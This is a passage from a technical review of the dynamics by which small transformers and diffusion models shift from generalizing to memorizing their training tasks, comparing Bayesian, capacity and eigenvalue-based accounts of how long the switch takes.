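$$\eta(t,K) = g\,t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(K) - \Delta S(K), \qquad \Delta S = \log 2\,\left(S_M^{\beta} - S_G^{\beta}\right).$$

In this model, the network's prediction is an average of the two ideal predictions, with weight $\sigma(\eta)$ on the memorizing one and $1-\sigma(\eta)$ on the generalizing one. At the start $\eta = -\Delta S$, so a large difference in complexity makes the network generalize. The evidence grows with training while $\Delta S$ stays constant, so the network eventually memorizes.

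### The crossover time and its slope

The switch comes when $\eta = 0$, which gives

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\Delta S}{g\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to $\log K$ gives the local slope,

$$\frac{d\log t^*}{d\log K} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{d\log \Delta S}{d\log K} - \frac{d\log \Delta L}{d\log K}\right).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\Delta S$ grows as $K^{0.8}$. If $\Delta L$ is constant, the slope is $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$, and doubling $K$ multiplies the switch time by 2.5. If $\Delta L$ falls as $K^{-0.2}$, the slope is $1.0/0.6 = 1.67$, and doubling $K$ multiplies the switch time by 3.2.

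$t^*$ grows faster than linearly in $K$ whenever the slope of $\Delta S$ minus the slope of $\Delta L$ exceeds $1-\alpha$, which is not guaranteed. For example, if $\alpha = 0.4$, $\Delta S$ grows as $K^{0.3}$ and $\Delta L$ falls as $K^{-0.3}$, then $t^*$ is exactly proportional to $K$.

The crossover time tends to infinity as $\Delta L$ vanishes, because each step then adds almost no evidence to overcome a fixed handicap. At $\alpha = 0.4$, halving the gap multiplies $t^*$ by 3.2. How soon this matters depends on how fast the gap closes, which one can estimate for urns. With eight colours and 128 draws, the standard large-sample formula puts the generalizing predictor's total extra loss, relative to an observer who knows the urn, at about 9 nats. The memorizing predictor's extra loss is close to its upper bound of $\log K$ as long as the draws are enough to identify the urn. The gap per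 sequence is therefore about $9 - \log K$ nats, or 4.8 nats at 64 urns and 3.5 at 256. The gap's local slope is about $-0.2$ at 64 urns and $-0.3$ at 256. In the invented case above, the slope of $t^*$ would rise from about 1.7 to 1.8 over this range, a change that few experiments could detect.

The estimate fails when $K$ is far above $e^9$, or about 8,000 urns. The training urns are then a large random sample of all possible urns, and the gap between the two ideal predictors falls as $1/K$. In the invented case, $t^*$ would still follow a power law, but with a steep slope of 3. The gap is never zero at a finite $K$, so the formula contains no capacity threshold $K_2$.

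This changes when the memorizing strategy is imperfect. Gibson and colleagues calculated the losses of their four Markov-chain strategies for sequences of 256 states. The loss of unigram retrieval rises with the number of chains, $K$, and eventually exceeds that of bigram inference. $\Delta L$ between these two strategies therefore reaches zero at a finite $K$, beyond which switching to unigram retrieval would no longer lower the network's loss.

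### Fits to trained networks

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on urns, on linear regression and on an item-label task in which every appearance of an item carries fresh random noise, so the target is never an exact copy. For each configuration of task, context length, number of dimensions and layer width, they trained 11 small transformers for 100,000 steps, one for each power of two from $K = 4$ to $K = 4{,}096$. They plotted each set of 11 runs against training time to map how the network's behaviour changes, which gave 72 maps in total.

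To estimate each predictor's complexity, they compressed its Python code, together with any table of numbers it needs, using four standard compression programs and kept the smallest file size. They evaluated the losses of the two ideal predictors directly. This left $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$ to fit, and they chose the values that brought the model's predictions closest to the transformer's on 80% of the points of a map.

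The model matches the networks closely. In regression, it accounts for 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs on average ($R^2 = 0.97$). The mean rank correlation with the networks' predictions for urns is 0.97, and the mean agreement in the item-label task is 0.92. The fitted weight on memorizing also correlates at 0.98 or higher with a measure, not used in the fit, of how close a network is to each predictor. The remaining 20% of each map served as a test. These points come from the same grid as the others, so they show that the model fills gaps well but are weaker evidence about values of $K$ or training times outside the grid.

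The model has three parameters per map, or 216 fitted numbers across 72 maps and 792 runs. An earlier method that fitted the mixture at every point needed hundreds of weights per map. Wurgaft and colleagues do not list the fitted values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $g$, but they plot $\beta$ against the width of the MLP, and it falls as the layer gets wider. Their ablations also give rough bounds. Without $\alpha$, the model memorizes much too quickly, so $\alpha$ must be above 0. Without $\beta$, it penalizes complexity much too heavily, so $\beta$ must be below 1.

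These corrections are large. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, an ideal Bayesian learner would have to overcome the 65,000 bits (about 45,000 nats) of the table for 256 urns. At 3.5 nats per sequence, this would take 13,000 sequences, or about 200 training steps at the batch size of 64. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network on 256 urns for 2 million steps. Most of the timing therefore comes from the fitted constants rather than the ideal calculation.

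The shape of the switch also constrains $\beta$. The log odds can be rewritten as

$$\eta = \Delta S\left[\left(\frac{t}{t^*}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1\right],$$

so $\Delta S$ determines how abrupt the switch is. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\Delta S = 5$, the weight on memorizing climbs from 10% to 90% between $0.38\,t^*$ and $1.84\,t^*$. With $\beta = 0.8$, the table for 256 urns would make $\Delta S$ several thousand, and the same climb would take about 0.2% of the crossover time. The measured curves rise gradually over much of a run. So $\beta$ is probably far below 0.8, and $\Delta S$ may grow much more slowly with $K$ than in the invented case. Whether $t^*$ then grows faster than linearly depends mostly on $\alpha$ and on the closing gap.

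### The measured growth

Wurgaft and colleagues measured $t^*$, defined as the step at which a network is equally close to both predictors, for urns with eight colours and 128 draws. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, and networks on 256 and 512 urns for millions of steps. The crossover time grew faster than linearly with $K$ and followed the predicted curve over most of the range. The two points at the highest task diversities depart from the curve because those networks moved towards memorization more slowly than predicted.

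These runs used a learning rate that decays as the inverse square root of the step number. With a constant learning rate, networks often levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor, whereas a Bayesian learner with enough data would match it. Lowering the rate gradually, known as annealing, brought them closer to the predicted path. Wurgaft and colleagues compare this, as "a very rough parallel", to a classic result about random sampling, in which slow cooling helps the sampler reach the most probable state. They attribute the two late points to annealing becoming less effective in long runs. A storage limit would also make the last points late, and two points are too few to distinguish the explanations.

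Annealing also makes the exponent hard to interpret. If the learning rate falls as $t^{-1/2}$, the sum of all learning rates up to step $t$ grows only as $t^{1/2}$. When the steps are small, a network's progress depends roughly on this sum, so a switch that needs twice the progress takes about four times as many steps. The schedule therefore doubles every exponent, and the $K^{0.7}$ law that follows from the kinetic account would appear as $K^{1.4}$. Wurgaft and colleagues correctly predicted faster-than-linear growth, but under this schedule it does not count against the kinetic account.

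Wurgaft and colleagues' data at high $K$ also bear on the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported. In regression with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but they approached the memorizing one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues infer that, with enough training, the crossover would probably occur at every task diversity they examined. This extrapolation assumes that the networks' approach to the memorizing predictor does not level off, as it did in some of their other runs.

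### Effective complexity instead of program length

Program length is a property of code and may not reflect how hard a program is for a transformer to implement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of the network itself, using singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same output.

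After $n$ samples, a Bayesian posterior cannot distinguish weight settings near a solution if their average losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The region of settings it cannot distinguish from the solution has a volume that shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda = d/2$, because the region narrows as $n^{-1/2}$ in each direction. Networks have many directions in which the weights can move without changing the output, so their $\lambda$ is less than $d/2$ and can be thought of as half the effective number of parameters.

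The total posterior weight of a solution is its fit to the data, $e^{-nL}$, times this volume. The log odds on memorizing are therefore

$$\eta = n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\log n,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the memorizing solution's $\lambda$ minus the generalizing solution's. If training steps stand in for samples, the switch comes at

$$\frac{t^*}{\log t^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

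The complex solution's handicap grows slowly during training here, whereas it is fixed in the model of Wurgaft and colleagues. Evidence accumulates in full, without being slowed by $\alpha$. When $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, $t^*$ rises from about 9,100 to 19,800, a log-log slope of 1.12. The slope with respect to this ratio is $\log t^*/(\log t^* - 1)$, which approaches 1 as $t^*$ increases. Growth much steeper than linear must therefore come from how $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta L$ change with $K$. If $\Delta\lambda$ were proportional to $K$ and $\Delta L$ fell as $K^{-0.2}$, the slope with respect to $K$ would be about 1.35 near $t^* = 9{,}100$.

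Carroll and colleagues used the formula to make a qualitative prediction, but did not test this law. They trained two-layer transformers on the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, with half the noise variance. They expected networks to memorize from the start at low $K$, to approach ridge regression and then move away from it at intermediate $K$, and to still be near it when training ended at high $K$. They found all three patterns. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks clearly approached ridge regression and then moved away, while those trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near it for all 150,000 steps.

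They then checked the two quantities in the formula. The loss gap between the ideal predictors shrank as $K$ grew, as expected. To estimate $\lambda$, they randomly perturbed each trained network's weights and measured the average rise in loss. Perturbations raise the loss more for a solution that occupies a small region, so its estimate is higher. For the networks that memorized, $\lambda$ increased with $K$ and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the task diversity where the detour first appeared. This is good evidence because they had not tuned $\lambda$ to match the timing of the switch.

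Above 32 tasks, however, the estimates stopped rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect that those networks had learned only part of the memorizing solution. At higher $K$, networks never memorized, so there was no memorizing solution to measure. The measured values of $\lambda$ therefore do not support any particular growth law for $\Delta\lambda$ over the range where $t^*$ becomes long.

Carroll and colleagues also recorded the step at which each network came closest to solving new tasks, before it began to shift towards memorization. This shift starts before the crossover.

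| Tasks ($K$) | Step of the turn |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

From 16 to 256 tasks the average slope is 0.88, but it is uneven. Doubling $K$ from 16 to 32 delayed the turn by 24%, while doubling it from 32 to 64 almost tripled the time to the turn. There was only one run for each $K$, so some of this unevenness may be chance. The learning-rate schedule also affects the slope here, but in the other direction. Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate linearly over the first 50,000 steps, and every turn in the table falls within that period. The sum of the learning rates therefore grows as $t^2$, and the exponent would be about 1.8 instead of 0.88 if it were measured against that sum. The schedule alone can thus produce a slope below or above one.

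### Objections to the Bayesian reading

Wurgaft and colleagues defend their use of compressed file size as a measure of complexity less than any other part of the model. They point out that compression is a standard way to get an upper bound on program length, which no algorithm can compute exactly. But they call the model's simple relation between program length and difficulty for a transformer "a crucial limitation" and suggest replacing it with measures such as $\lambda$.

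The model failed to predict one of Wurgaft and colleagues' results. In the item-label task with 16 dimensions, networks memorized readily when there were few items, but the two compressed programs were about equally long and the loss gap was too small for the model to favour memorizing. To make the model fit, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the file size of the generalizing predictor by five in the three configurations affected. The correction makes sense, since copying a noisy match is probably harder for a small transformer than storing a few labels, but it means that file size did not predict which strategy would be simpler for the network.

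File size has another drawback for studying how $t^*$ scales. A table of $K$ random urns cannot be compressed much, so its size must grow in proportion to $K$, whether or not each extra urn is equally hard for a network to store. The fitted $\beta$ then has to account for whatever file size does not capture. Measuring $\lambda$ avoids this problem, but only for solutions that a network reaches.

A related worry is that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the behaviour these parameters are supposed to explain, whereas in the kinetic account $\nu$ was estimated from separate networks and then used to predict the exponent of the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that so few parameters could hardly reproduce so many runs by accident, and that dropping any of the three makes the fit worse. The model is also less flexible than three free parameters would suggest, because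 a single $\alpha$ sets both the gradual rise towards memorization at fixed $K$ and the delay between different values of $K$, while $\beta$ affects both the abruptness and the timing of the switch. It would still be better to measure $\alpha$ independently. Since $\alpha$ is defined as the exponent of a loss curve, one could estimate it from the training loss and compare it with the fitted value.

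The most basic objection is that gradient descent does not sample from a posterior, though neither group claims that it does. Wurgaft and colleagues describe what the network ends up doing and leave open how training produces it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that loss and $\lambda$ shape the path of gradient descent through some principle, not yet worked out, that "qualitatively" resembles Bayesian selection. They also assume that the smaller terms in their formula cancel, an assumption that may fail early in training.

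I think these replies are fair as far as they go, but they weaken the case for using the formulas to predict an exponent.

A Bayesian posterior depends on the data and the prior, not on the learning rate. However, in one regression experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, annealing the learning rate brought the network onto the predicted path after 500 warm-up steps but not after 5,000. In the Markov-chain experiments, chance also determined which strategy a network acquired near $K_1$, whereas a Bayesian average would give every network much the same mixture of strategies.

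Carroll and colleagues report a more direct conflict. By their formula, the memorizing solution should eventually overtake ridge regression at every finite $K$, but their networks with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of moving away from ridge regression. They consider four explanations, without reaching a firm conclusion: the network cannot store that many tasks, training was too short, the weights lose their ability to change late in training, or training departs from Bayesian selection in some other way. They think too little training is a less likely cause, because networks near the threshold turned away from ridge regression at around 30,000 steps, long before the runs ended. They find some support for the weights becoming less able to change, since $\lambda$ fell in all their networks at roughly the stage when those with high $K$ should have turned.

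Training several networks on the same sequences in the same order, and varying only the learning rate, could separate the effect of evidence from that of the optimizer. If accumulated evidence determines when the crossover happens, it should happen after about the same number of sequences in every network. If the speed of learning determines it, halving the learning rate should roughly double $t^*$.

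## The capacity account: a limit beyond which the switch never comes

Limited storage was one possible reason why Carroll and colleagues' networks never switched away from ridge regression at high task diversity. The capacity account uses the same idea to explain the timing of the switch. As the number of tasks $K$ approaches the capacity threshold $K_2$, a network with a fixed number of weights can store each task less precisely. The advantage of memorizing over generalizing therefore shrinks, and the switch takes longer. Above $K_2$, memorizing has no advantage, so the switch never happens.

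The limit must come from the network, because ideal bigram retrieval, like the ideal memorizing predictor for urns, has the lower loss at every finite $K$. But a real network can only approximate the ideal retriever, and Gibson and colleagues expect that this could give retrieval the higher loss when $K$ is large.

### Timing the switch

To look for the limit, Gibson and colleagues measured how long their two-layer transformers took to start memorizing after they had learned to generalize. The waiting time, $\Delta\tau$, runs from the sharp drop in loss when bigram inference forms to the first step at which the training loss falls below that of ideal bigram inference. A network cannot get below that loss without memorizing something about the training chains. The waiting time grew as

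$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2-K)^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \approx 2, \quad K_2 \approx 7{,}000,$$

where $\kappa$ is the divergence exponent. With $\kappa = 2$, halving the distance to the limit makes the wait four times as long.

This end point comes before the crossover time $t^*$, because a little memorization can lower the loss while the network still mostly generalizes. A network could pass this point and never reach $t^*$.

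Each point in the fit is the median over four networks with different random initializations. Gibson and colleagues fitted the divergence "with a linear offset" but do not give the formula, so the offset could be an added constant or a term proportional to $K$. Their main runs cover the powers of two from 8 to 1,024 chains, at a million training steps each. Only four of these values lie above $K_1$, and the formula has at least four free parameters ($K_2$, $\kappa$, an overall scale and the offset), so the fit tests the law only to the extent that it includes other values of $K$.

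### A slope that starts near zero

Without the offset, the local slope follows from taking logarithms. Since $\log \Delta\tau = \text{const} - \kappa\log(K_2-K)$, differentiating with respect to $K$ gives $\kappa/(K_2-K)$. Multiplying by $K$ turns this into a slope with respect to $\log K$:

$$\frac{d\log\Delta\tau}{d\log K} = \frac{\kappa K}{K_2-K}.$$

With the fitted values, the slope is 0.33 at 1,000 chains, 2 at 3,500 and 12 at 6,000. It passes 1 at $K = K_2/(1+\kappa)$, or about 2,300 chains. The slope of $t^*$ itself would be slightly lower, because $t^*$ also includes the time bigram inference takes to form, which hardly depends on $K$.

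The law is almost flat at low $K$ because the wait depends only on the remaining room, $K_2-K$. Going from 128 chains to 1,024 reduces this room from 6,872 to 5,976, and the wait grows by only 32%. Yet a network surely needs more time to memorize 1,024 chains than 128, even with unlimited room. If memorization time grew as $K^{0.7}$, as in Nguyen and Reddy's item-label task, it would increase more than fourfold over this range.

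The offset may account for some of this missing growth. If it is proportional to $K$, the slope of the total is an average of 1 and $\kappa K/(K_2-K)$, weighted by each term's share of the wait. At 1,000 chains, equal shares would give a slope of 0.67. A positive constant offset would instead make the curve even flatter, and a negative one would make it steeper. So for $K$ well below the limit, the measured slope could depend more on the offset than on $\kappa$ or $K_2$.

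Multiplying the two effects, $\Delta\tau \propto K^{\nu}(K_2-K)^{-\kappa}$, might be a more natural way to include the time needed for memorization. This adds the memorization exponent $\nu$ to the slope, which would then be about 1.03 at 1,000 chains if $\nu$ were also 0.7 for Markov chains.

### The trade-off between the limit and the exponent

Nobody has observed the divergence. Gibson and colleagues note that the loss at high $K$ keeps falling slowly, so a network that still generalizes at the end of a run might memorize later. The estimate of $K_2$ comes from how the curve bends at lower $K$.

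Far below the limit, a larger $\kappa$ has almost the same effect as a smaller $K_2$. The slope there is roughly $\kappa K/K_2$, so the data determine the ratio $\kappa/K_2$ much better than either number alone. The table compares four laws without offsets that all predict the same 32% growth from 128 to 1,024 chains. Each entry is the wait relative to that at 128 chains.

| Law | 512 chains | 1,024 chains | 3,500 chains | 6,000 chains |
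|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa=1$, $K_2=3{,}800$ | 1.12 | 1.32 | 12 | never switches |
| $\kappa=2$, $K_2=7{,}000$ | 1.12 | 1.32 | 3.9 | 47 |
| $\kappa=3$, $K_2=10{,}200$ | 1.12 | 1.32 | 3.4 | 14 |
| exponential, no limit | 1.13 | 1.32 | 2.9 | 6.2 |

At 512 chains, the four laws differ by less than 1%, and medians of four networks are unlikely to be that precise. The last row gives the law as $\kappa$ and $K_2$ both grow without bound at a fixed ratio. This version has no capacity threshold, so data from this range could not even show that one exists.

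Runs with several thousand chains would easily distinguish the laws. If the wait were half a million steps at 1,000 chains, the fitted law would predict 18 million at 6,000. That is long for such a small network, but less than the 50 million steps Singh and colleagues used in their first study of transience. A switch at 8,000 chains would be even more decisive because it would rule out a limit of 7,000.

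### Partial memorization

Gibson and colleagues also estimated $K_2$ by counting the chains a network had memorized, which required no timing measurements. They counted a training chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 nats per prediction below that of ideal bigram inference.

They chose this margin by training three networks on an endless supply of new chains, so there was nothing to memorize. On 10,000 test chains, the mean and standard deviation of the loss difference were both about 0.001. The mean must be positive, because no predictor can beat the ideal generalizer on average over new chains. The margin is therefore about two standard deviations below the mean, and if the differences follow a bell curve, only about 2% of chains would by chance count as memorized.

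The memorized share rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and Gibson and colleagues fitted each curve to find its final level. The final level was below 100% with about 256 chains or more. A straight line through the final levels reaches zero at about 5,000 chains, which they consider consistent with the 7,000 they got from the waiting times.

The agreement is reassuring but fairly loose. For 6,000 chains, one estimate predicts a late switch and the other predicts no memorization. Both also extrapolate from finite runs of the same kind of network, so if memorization at high $K$ is just very slow, it could bias both estimates in the same direction. Counting every chain on which the network does better, however slightly, changed the slope of the line, so it could also change where the line reaches zero.

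It is also odd for the share to fall to zero, because a fixed capacity would make it fall as $1/K$ and never reach zero. A network with room for exactly 500 chains, for example, should memorize half of 1,000 chains and a tenth of 5,000. If the share instead fell in a straight line from 100% at 256 chains to zero at 5,000, the network would memorize about 840 chains out of 1,000 but only about 470 out of 4,500.

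Perhaps chains interfere with each other, so that a crowded network cannot retrieve any of them well. Gibson and colleagues interpret $K_2$ in roughly this way. But the true curve could also flatten beyond the measured range, in which case some chains would remain memorized at any $K$. Whether the average loss ever dropped below that of ideal bigram inference would then depend on how close the network's own bigram inference came to the ideal. By the measurement above, it falls short by about 0.001 nats, so a finite $K_2$ could result partly from imperfect generalization.

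Partial memorization does suggest where an exponent of 2 might come from. Gibson and colleagues took $\kappa$ from the fit, not from a theory of the switch, but a simple argument can produce it. Suppose that, after $t$ steps, the network's loss exceeds that of ideal bigram inference by

$$B\,t^{-a} - G(K),$$

where the first term is what the network has yet to learn and $G$ is the total gain from the chains it has room to memorize. The loss crosses the ideal one when the two terms are equal, at $t = (B/G)^{1/a}$. If the memorized share falls in a straight line to zero at $K_2$ and each memorized chain contributes equally, $G$ is proportional to $K_2-K$, and

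$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2-K)^{-1/a}.$$

An exponent of 2 then means $a = 1/2$, so the loss falls as one over the square root of training time. The Bayesian formula gives the same result if $\alpha = 1/2$ and its loss gap shrinks linearly to zero at $K_2$.

If this argument is right, $\kappa$ reflects how fast the loss falls, not storage, so a different learning-rate schedule could change $\kappa$ without moving $K_2$. Researchers could test this by measuring $a$ from the loss curves, which would also remove one free parameter from the fit.

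### Where the network runs out of room

Gibson and colleagues traced how information flows through a network that has memorized its chains, and found a circuit with three stages. An encoder, made up of the first attention layer and the first MLP, turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. A decoder, the second MLP, then combines the average with the current state to predict the next one. If $s_i$ is the state at position $i$, $\lambda$ the encoder and $\psi$ the decoder, the prediction is

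$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi = \psi(s_n,\varphi).$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of states so far. The average $\varphi$ is called the task vector because it identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced it with the task vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the other chain's probabilities. The encoder must be nonlinear, because if it only added a vector for the first state to a vector for the second, the average would record how often each state occurs but not which states follow which.

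To find the bottleneck, they built a smaller model with only these three stages. It receives the pairs directly and takes a plain average, so it needs no attention layers. It also cannot form the matching circuit that normally carries out bigram inference. They searched for the largest $K$ at which the small model's training loss fell below that of ideal bigram inference within 400,000 steps. This limit is this model's counterpart of $K_2$.

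The limit grew roughly exponentially with $D_\varphi$, the number of entries in the task vector. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers lowered the limit about tenfold, while adding a second hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed it.

Exponential growth makes sense if the task vector works as a label. Averages over a finite sequence are noisy, so only a few levels of each entry can be told apart. Even with two levels per entry, ten entries can label 1,024 chains and twenty can label about a million. The growth was not perfectly regular and became faster above about 60 entries. At 100 entries, the vector can hold the frequencies of all 100 possible pairs. The decoder can then get the transition probabilities from the vector and generalize to new chains, instead of using the vector only as a label for memorized ones.

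The decoder's task is harder, because it must produce the right probabilities for every label. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 256 chains have about 23,000. The decoder in the full transformer has about 33,000 weights, so memorization plausibly starts to be incomplete at around 256 chains. With 7,000 chains, the total is 630,000 probabilities, almost seven for every weight in the whole network. Near $K_2$, the network could store at most a coarse summary of each chain.

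The small model is better evidence for where the bottleneck lies than for the value of $K_2$. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, but the small model's limit with one hidden layer is only around 100 chains, far below 7,000. It reaches the thousands only with two layers. Part of this gap is expected because the full transformer can already generalize, so even crude memories push its loss below the ideal, whereas the small model has to make its whole prediction from memory.

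The fixed run length is a bigger problem for the capacity account. A decoder that learns slowly would fail the 400,000-step test just like one that is too small, so the tenfold drop could be partly due to slow learning. Repeating the search with runs ten times as long would help to settle this, because a true storage limit should hardly change.

### A diversity threshold without a switching time

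*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact theory of a diversity threshold for a simpler network. The network is a single attention layer, without the usual softmax normalization, that performs linear regression. The tasks are $K$ random vectors, each with $d$ entries. The layer's prediction is linear in one matrix of adjustable weights, so training reduces to ridge regression, and a formula gives the final weights directly.

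Letey (2025), in *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, gives a simple version of the result. Let $g$ be the network's error on new tasks minus its error on training tasks. For large $d$, many training sequences and a long context,

$$g \to \begin{cases}\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\right)\left(1-\dfrac{K}{d}\right) & K<d,\\[2mm] 0 & K>d,\end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the outputs. With 100 dimensions and no noise, the gap is 0.5 for 50 tasks and disappears at 100.

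The factor $1-K/d$ is the average share of a new random vector's squared length that lies outside the span of the $K$ training vectors, which cover only $K$ of the $d$ dimensions. A network that has learned to use only directions within the span misses this part. The share falls to zero once the training tasks span all $d$ dimensions.

The layer's weight matrix describes which directions the tasks occupy instead of storing each task, so this threshold does not come from running out of room for a list of tasks. It depends on the dimension of the tasks, whereas the $K_2$ of Gibson and colleagues should depend on the size of the network. Raventós and colleagues used eight-dimensional tasks and found a threshold above 16,000 tasks in their larger transformer. The linear theory would put the threshold at eight if applied to so few dimensions.

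The theory of Lu and colleagues also does not include training time. It describes the weights that minimize the training loss and how they depend on the number of training sequences, but not how the weights change during training, so it predicts neither $t^*$ nor $\kappa$. Predicting either would require solving for the weights during gradient descent, and doing so for a network that can store individual tasks.

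## How the crossover moves with the number of training examples

When training reuses a fixed set of $n$ examples, so that the network can memorize them, a larger $n$ can either delay or hasten the change of strategy. Diffusion models, which generate images or text, first learn to produce new samples and later start to reproduce training samples, and more data delays this change. Small networks trained on arithmetic often memorize their examples early and generalize much later, a pattern known as grokking, and more data makes them generalize sooner.

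### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training step adds random noise $\xi$ of strength $h$ to a training image $x$, which gives $y = x + h\xi$. The network estimates $\xi$ from $y$ and $h$, and training minimizes the average squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the clean image. For a training set of $n$ images, the estimate with the lowest possible training loss is

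$$\hat x(y) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\, e^{-|y-x_i|^2/2h^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-|y-x_i|^2/2h^2}} .$$

The memorizing predictor takes a weighted average over the $n$ training images, as it did over the $K$ urns in the urn task. The generalizing predictor averages over every image that the data distribution could produce.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images with values 0 and 1, and the noisy pixel is 0.4. With $h = 1$, the two weights are almost equal and the estimate is 0.48. With $h = 0.1$, the first image gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the estimate is almost 0. At low noise, the memorizing predictor therefore maps every input to the nearest training image, so it only generates copies of the training images. As in the urn task, the memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, so long training favours it.

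### Copying starts after a time proportional to the dataset size

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on photographs of faces, reduced to 32 by 32 grey pixels. They varied the number of training images, $n$, from 128 to 32,768. Their network was a U-Net, a common type of image network, with a base width $W$ of 16, 32 or 64 channels, which gives 1, 4 or 16 million weights. Runs lasted at least two million steps and at most 11 million.

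At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and measured quality and copying. For quality, they used a standard score that compares the generated images as a group with real images from outside the training set. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. Stricter and looser thresholds gave the same scaling.

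With $W = 32$, the quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps at every $n$. Copies appeared only after about $300n$ steps, or roughly 310,000 steps for 1,024 images and 1.2 million for 4,096. Both times were shorter in wider networks:

$$t_{\rm gen} \propto \frac{1}{W}, \qquad t_{\rm mem} \propto \frac{n}{W},$$

where $t_{\rm gen}$ is the time at which good new images appear and $t_{\rm mem}$ the time at which copying begins. Putting in the measured values gives about $3{,}000{,}000/W$ steps for the first and $10{,}000\,n/W$ for the second. The two times coincide at about 300 images, whatever the width, and with fewer images copying starts before the quality has levelled off.

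Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the experiment on data with a known distribution, a mixture of two eight-dimensional Gaussian clouds. They trained a small fully connected network, varying $n$ from 128 to 4,096 at a width of 128, and varying the width from 64 to 128 to 256 at $n = 2{,}048$. Copying again started at a time proportional to $n/W$. The generalization time did not depend on $n$, but its dependence on width was unclear. With the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient descent, generalization and copying both began in far fewer steps, and the time at which copying started was still proportional to $n$.

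$t_{\rm mem}$ grew in proportion to $n$ even when Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the entire dataset at every step, with 128 to 512 faces. They ran this test because the network might simply need to see each image a fixed number of times. In the main runs each step used a batch of 512 images (or the whole dataset, if it was smaller), so doubling $n$ halved how often each image appeared. With full-dataset training, each image has appeared the same number of times by a given step, whatever the value of $n$. The Gaussian-mixture runs also used the full dataset at every step, over a much wider range of $n$.

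### Where the factor of $n$ comes from

Training minimizes the average loss over the $n$ training images, so each image has a weight of $1/n$ in the full-dataset gradient. Its average weight is the same with batches of $B$ images, because it appears in a fraction $B/n$ of the steps with a weight of $1/B$. Learning what is specific to one image therefore takes time proportional to $n$. Learning what the images have in common does not slow down as $n$ grows, because all of them contribute to it.

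Bonnaire and colleagues derived this in a random-features network, which has a hidden layer of $W$ units with fixed random weights and trains only the output weights. The data are $d$-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Because the output is linear in the trained weights, gradient descent learns along independent directions at different speeds. The speeds depend on the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between the hidden units' activities on noisy training data. A direction with eigenvalue $\mu$ takes a time proportional to $W/\mu$ to learn.

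When $W$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ much larger than $d$, two groups of eigenvalues matter. There are $d$ large ones, which are proportional to $W$ and do not depend on $n$. They correspond to the overall shape of the distribution, and the network learns them in a time $W/W$, a constant. Another $n$ eigenvalues, as many as there are examples, lie between the two values of

$$\mu \approx v^2\left(\sqrt{\frac{W}{n}} \pm 1\right)^2,$$

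where $v$ depends on the noise level and the activation function. If $n$ is far below $W$, all of these are close to $v^2W/n$, so the learning time is proportional to $W/(W/n) = n$. The remaining directions affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

The width cancels from both times because the model divides its output by $\sqrt{W}$. Without this division, the model would learn every direction $W$ times faster at the same learning rate, and both times would shrink as $1/W$, as they do in the U-Nets.

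The formula also shows where the linear law should fail. Bonnaire and colleagues define $t_{\rm mem}$ by the smallest eigenvalue in the second group, which gives

$$t_{\rm mem} \propto \frac{n}{\left(1-\sqrt{n/W}\right)^2}.$$

The local slope is then $1/(1-\sqrt{n/W})$, which is 1.1 at $n = W/100$ and 2 at $n = W/4$. Close to $n = W$, the time grows as $(W-n)^{-2}$. This exponent matches the divergence exponent $\kappa \approx 2$ that Gibson and colleagues fitted for Markov chains, though this may be a coincidence, since a random-features network is far simpler than their transformers. At any fixed noise level, a small constant in the full formula keeps the time finite.

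The smallest eigenvalue determines when the network finishes memorizing. Using the largest eigenvalue in the group, which determines when memorization starts, changes the minus sign in the formula to a plus and gives a slope of 0.67 at $n = W/4$. The same network could therefore show a slope well above or well below one near its limit, depending on whether the experimenter times the end or the start of memorization.

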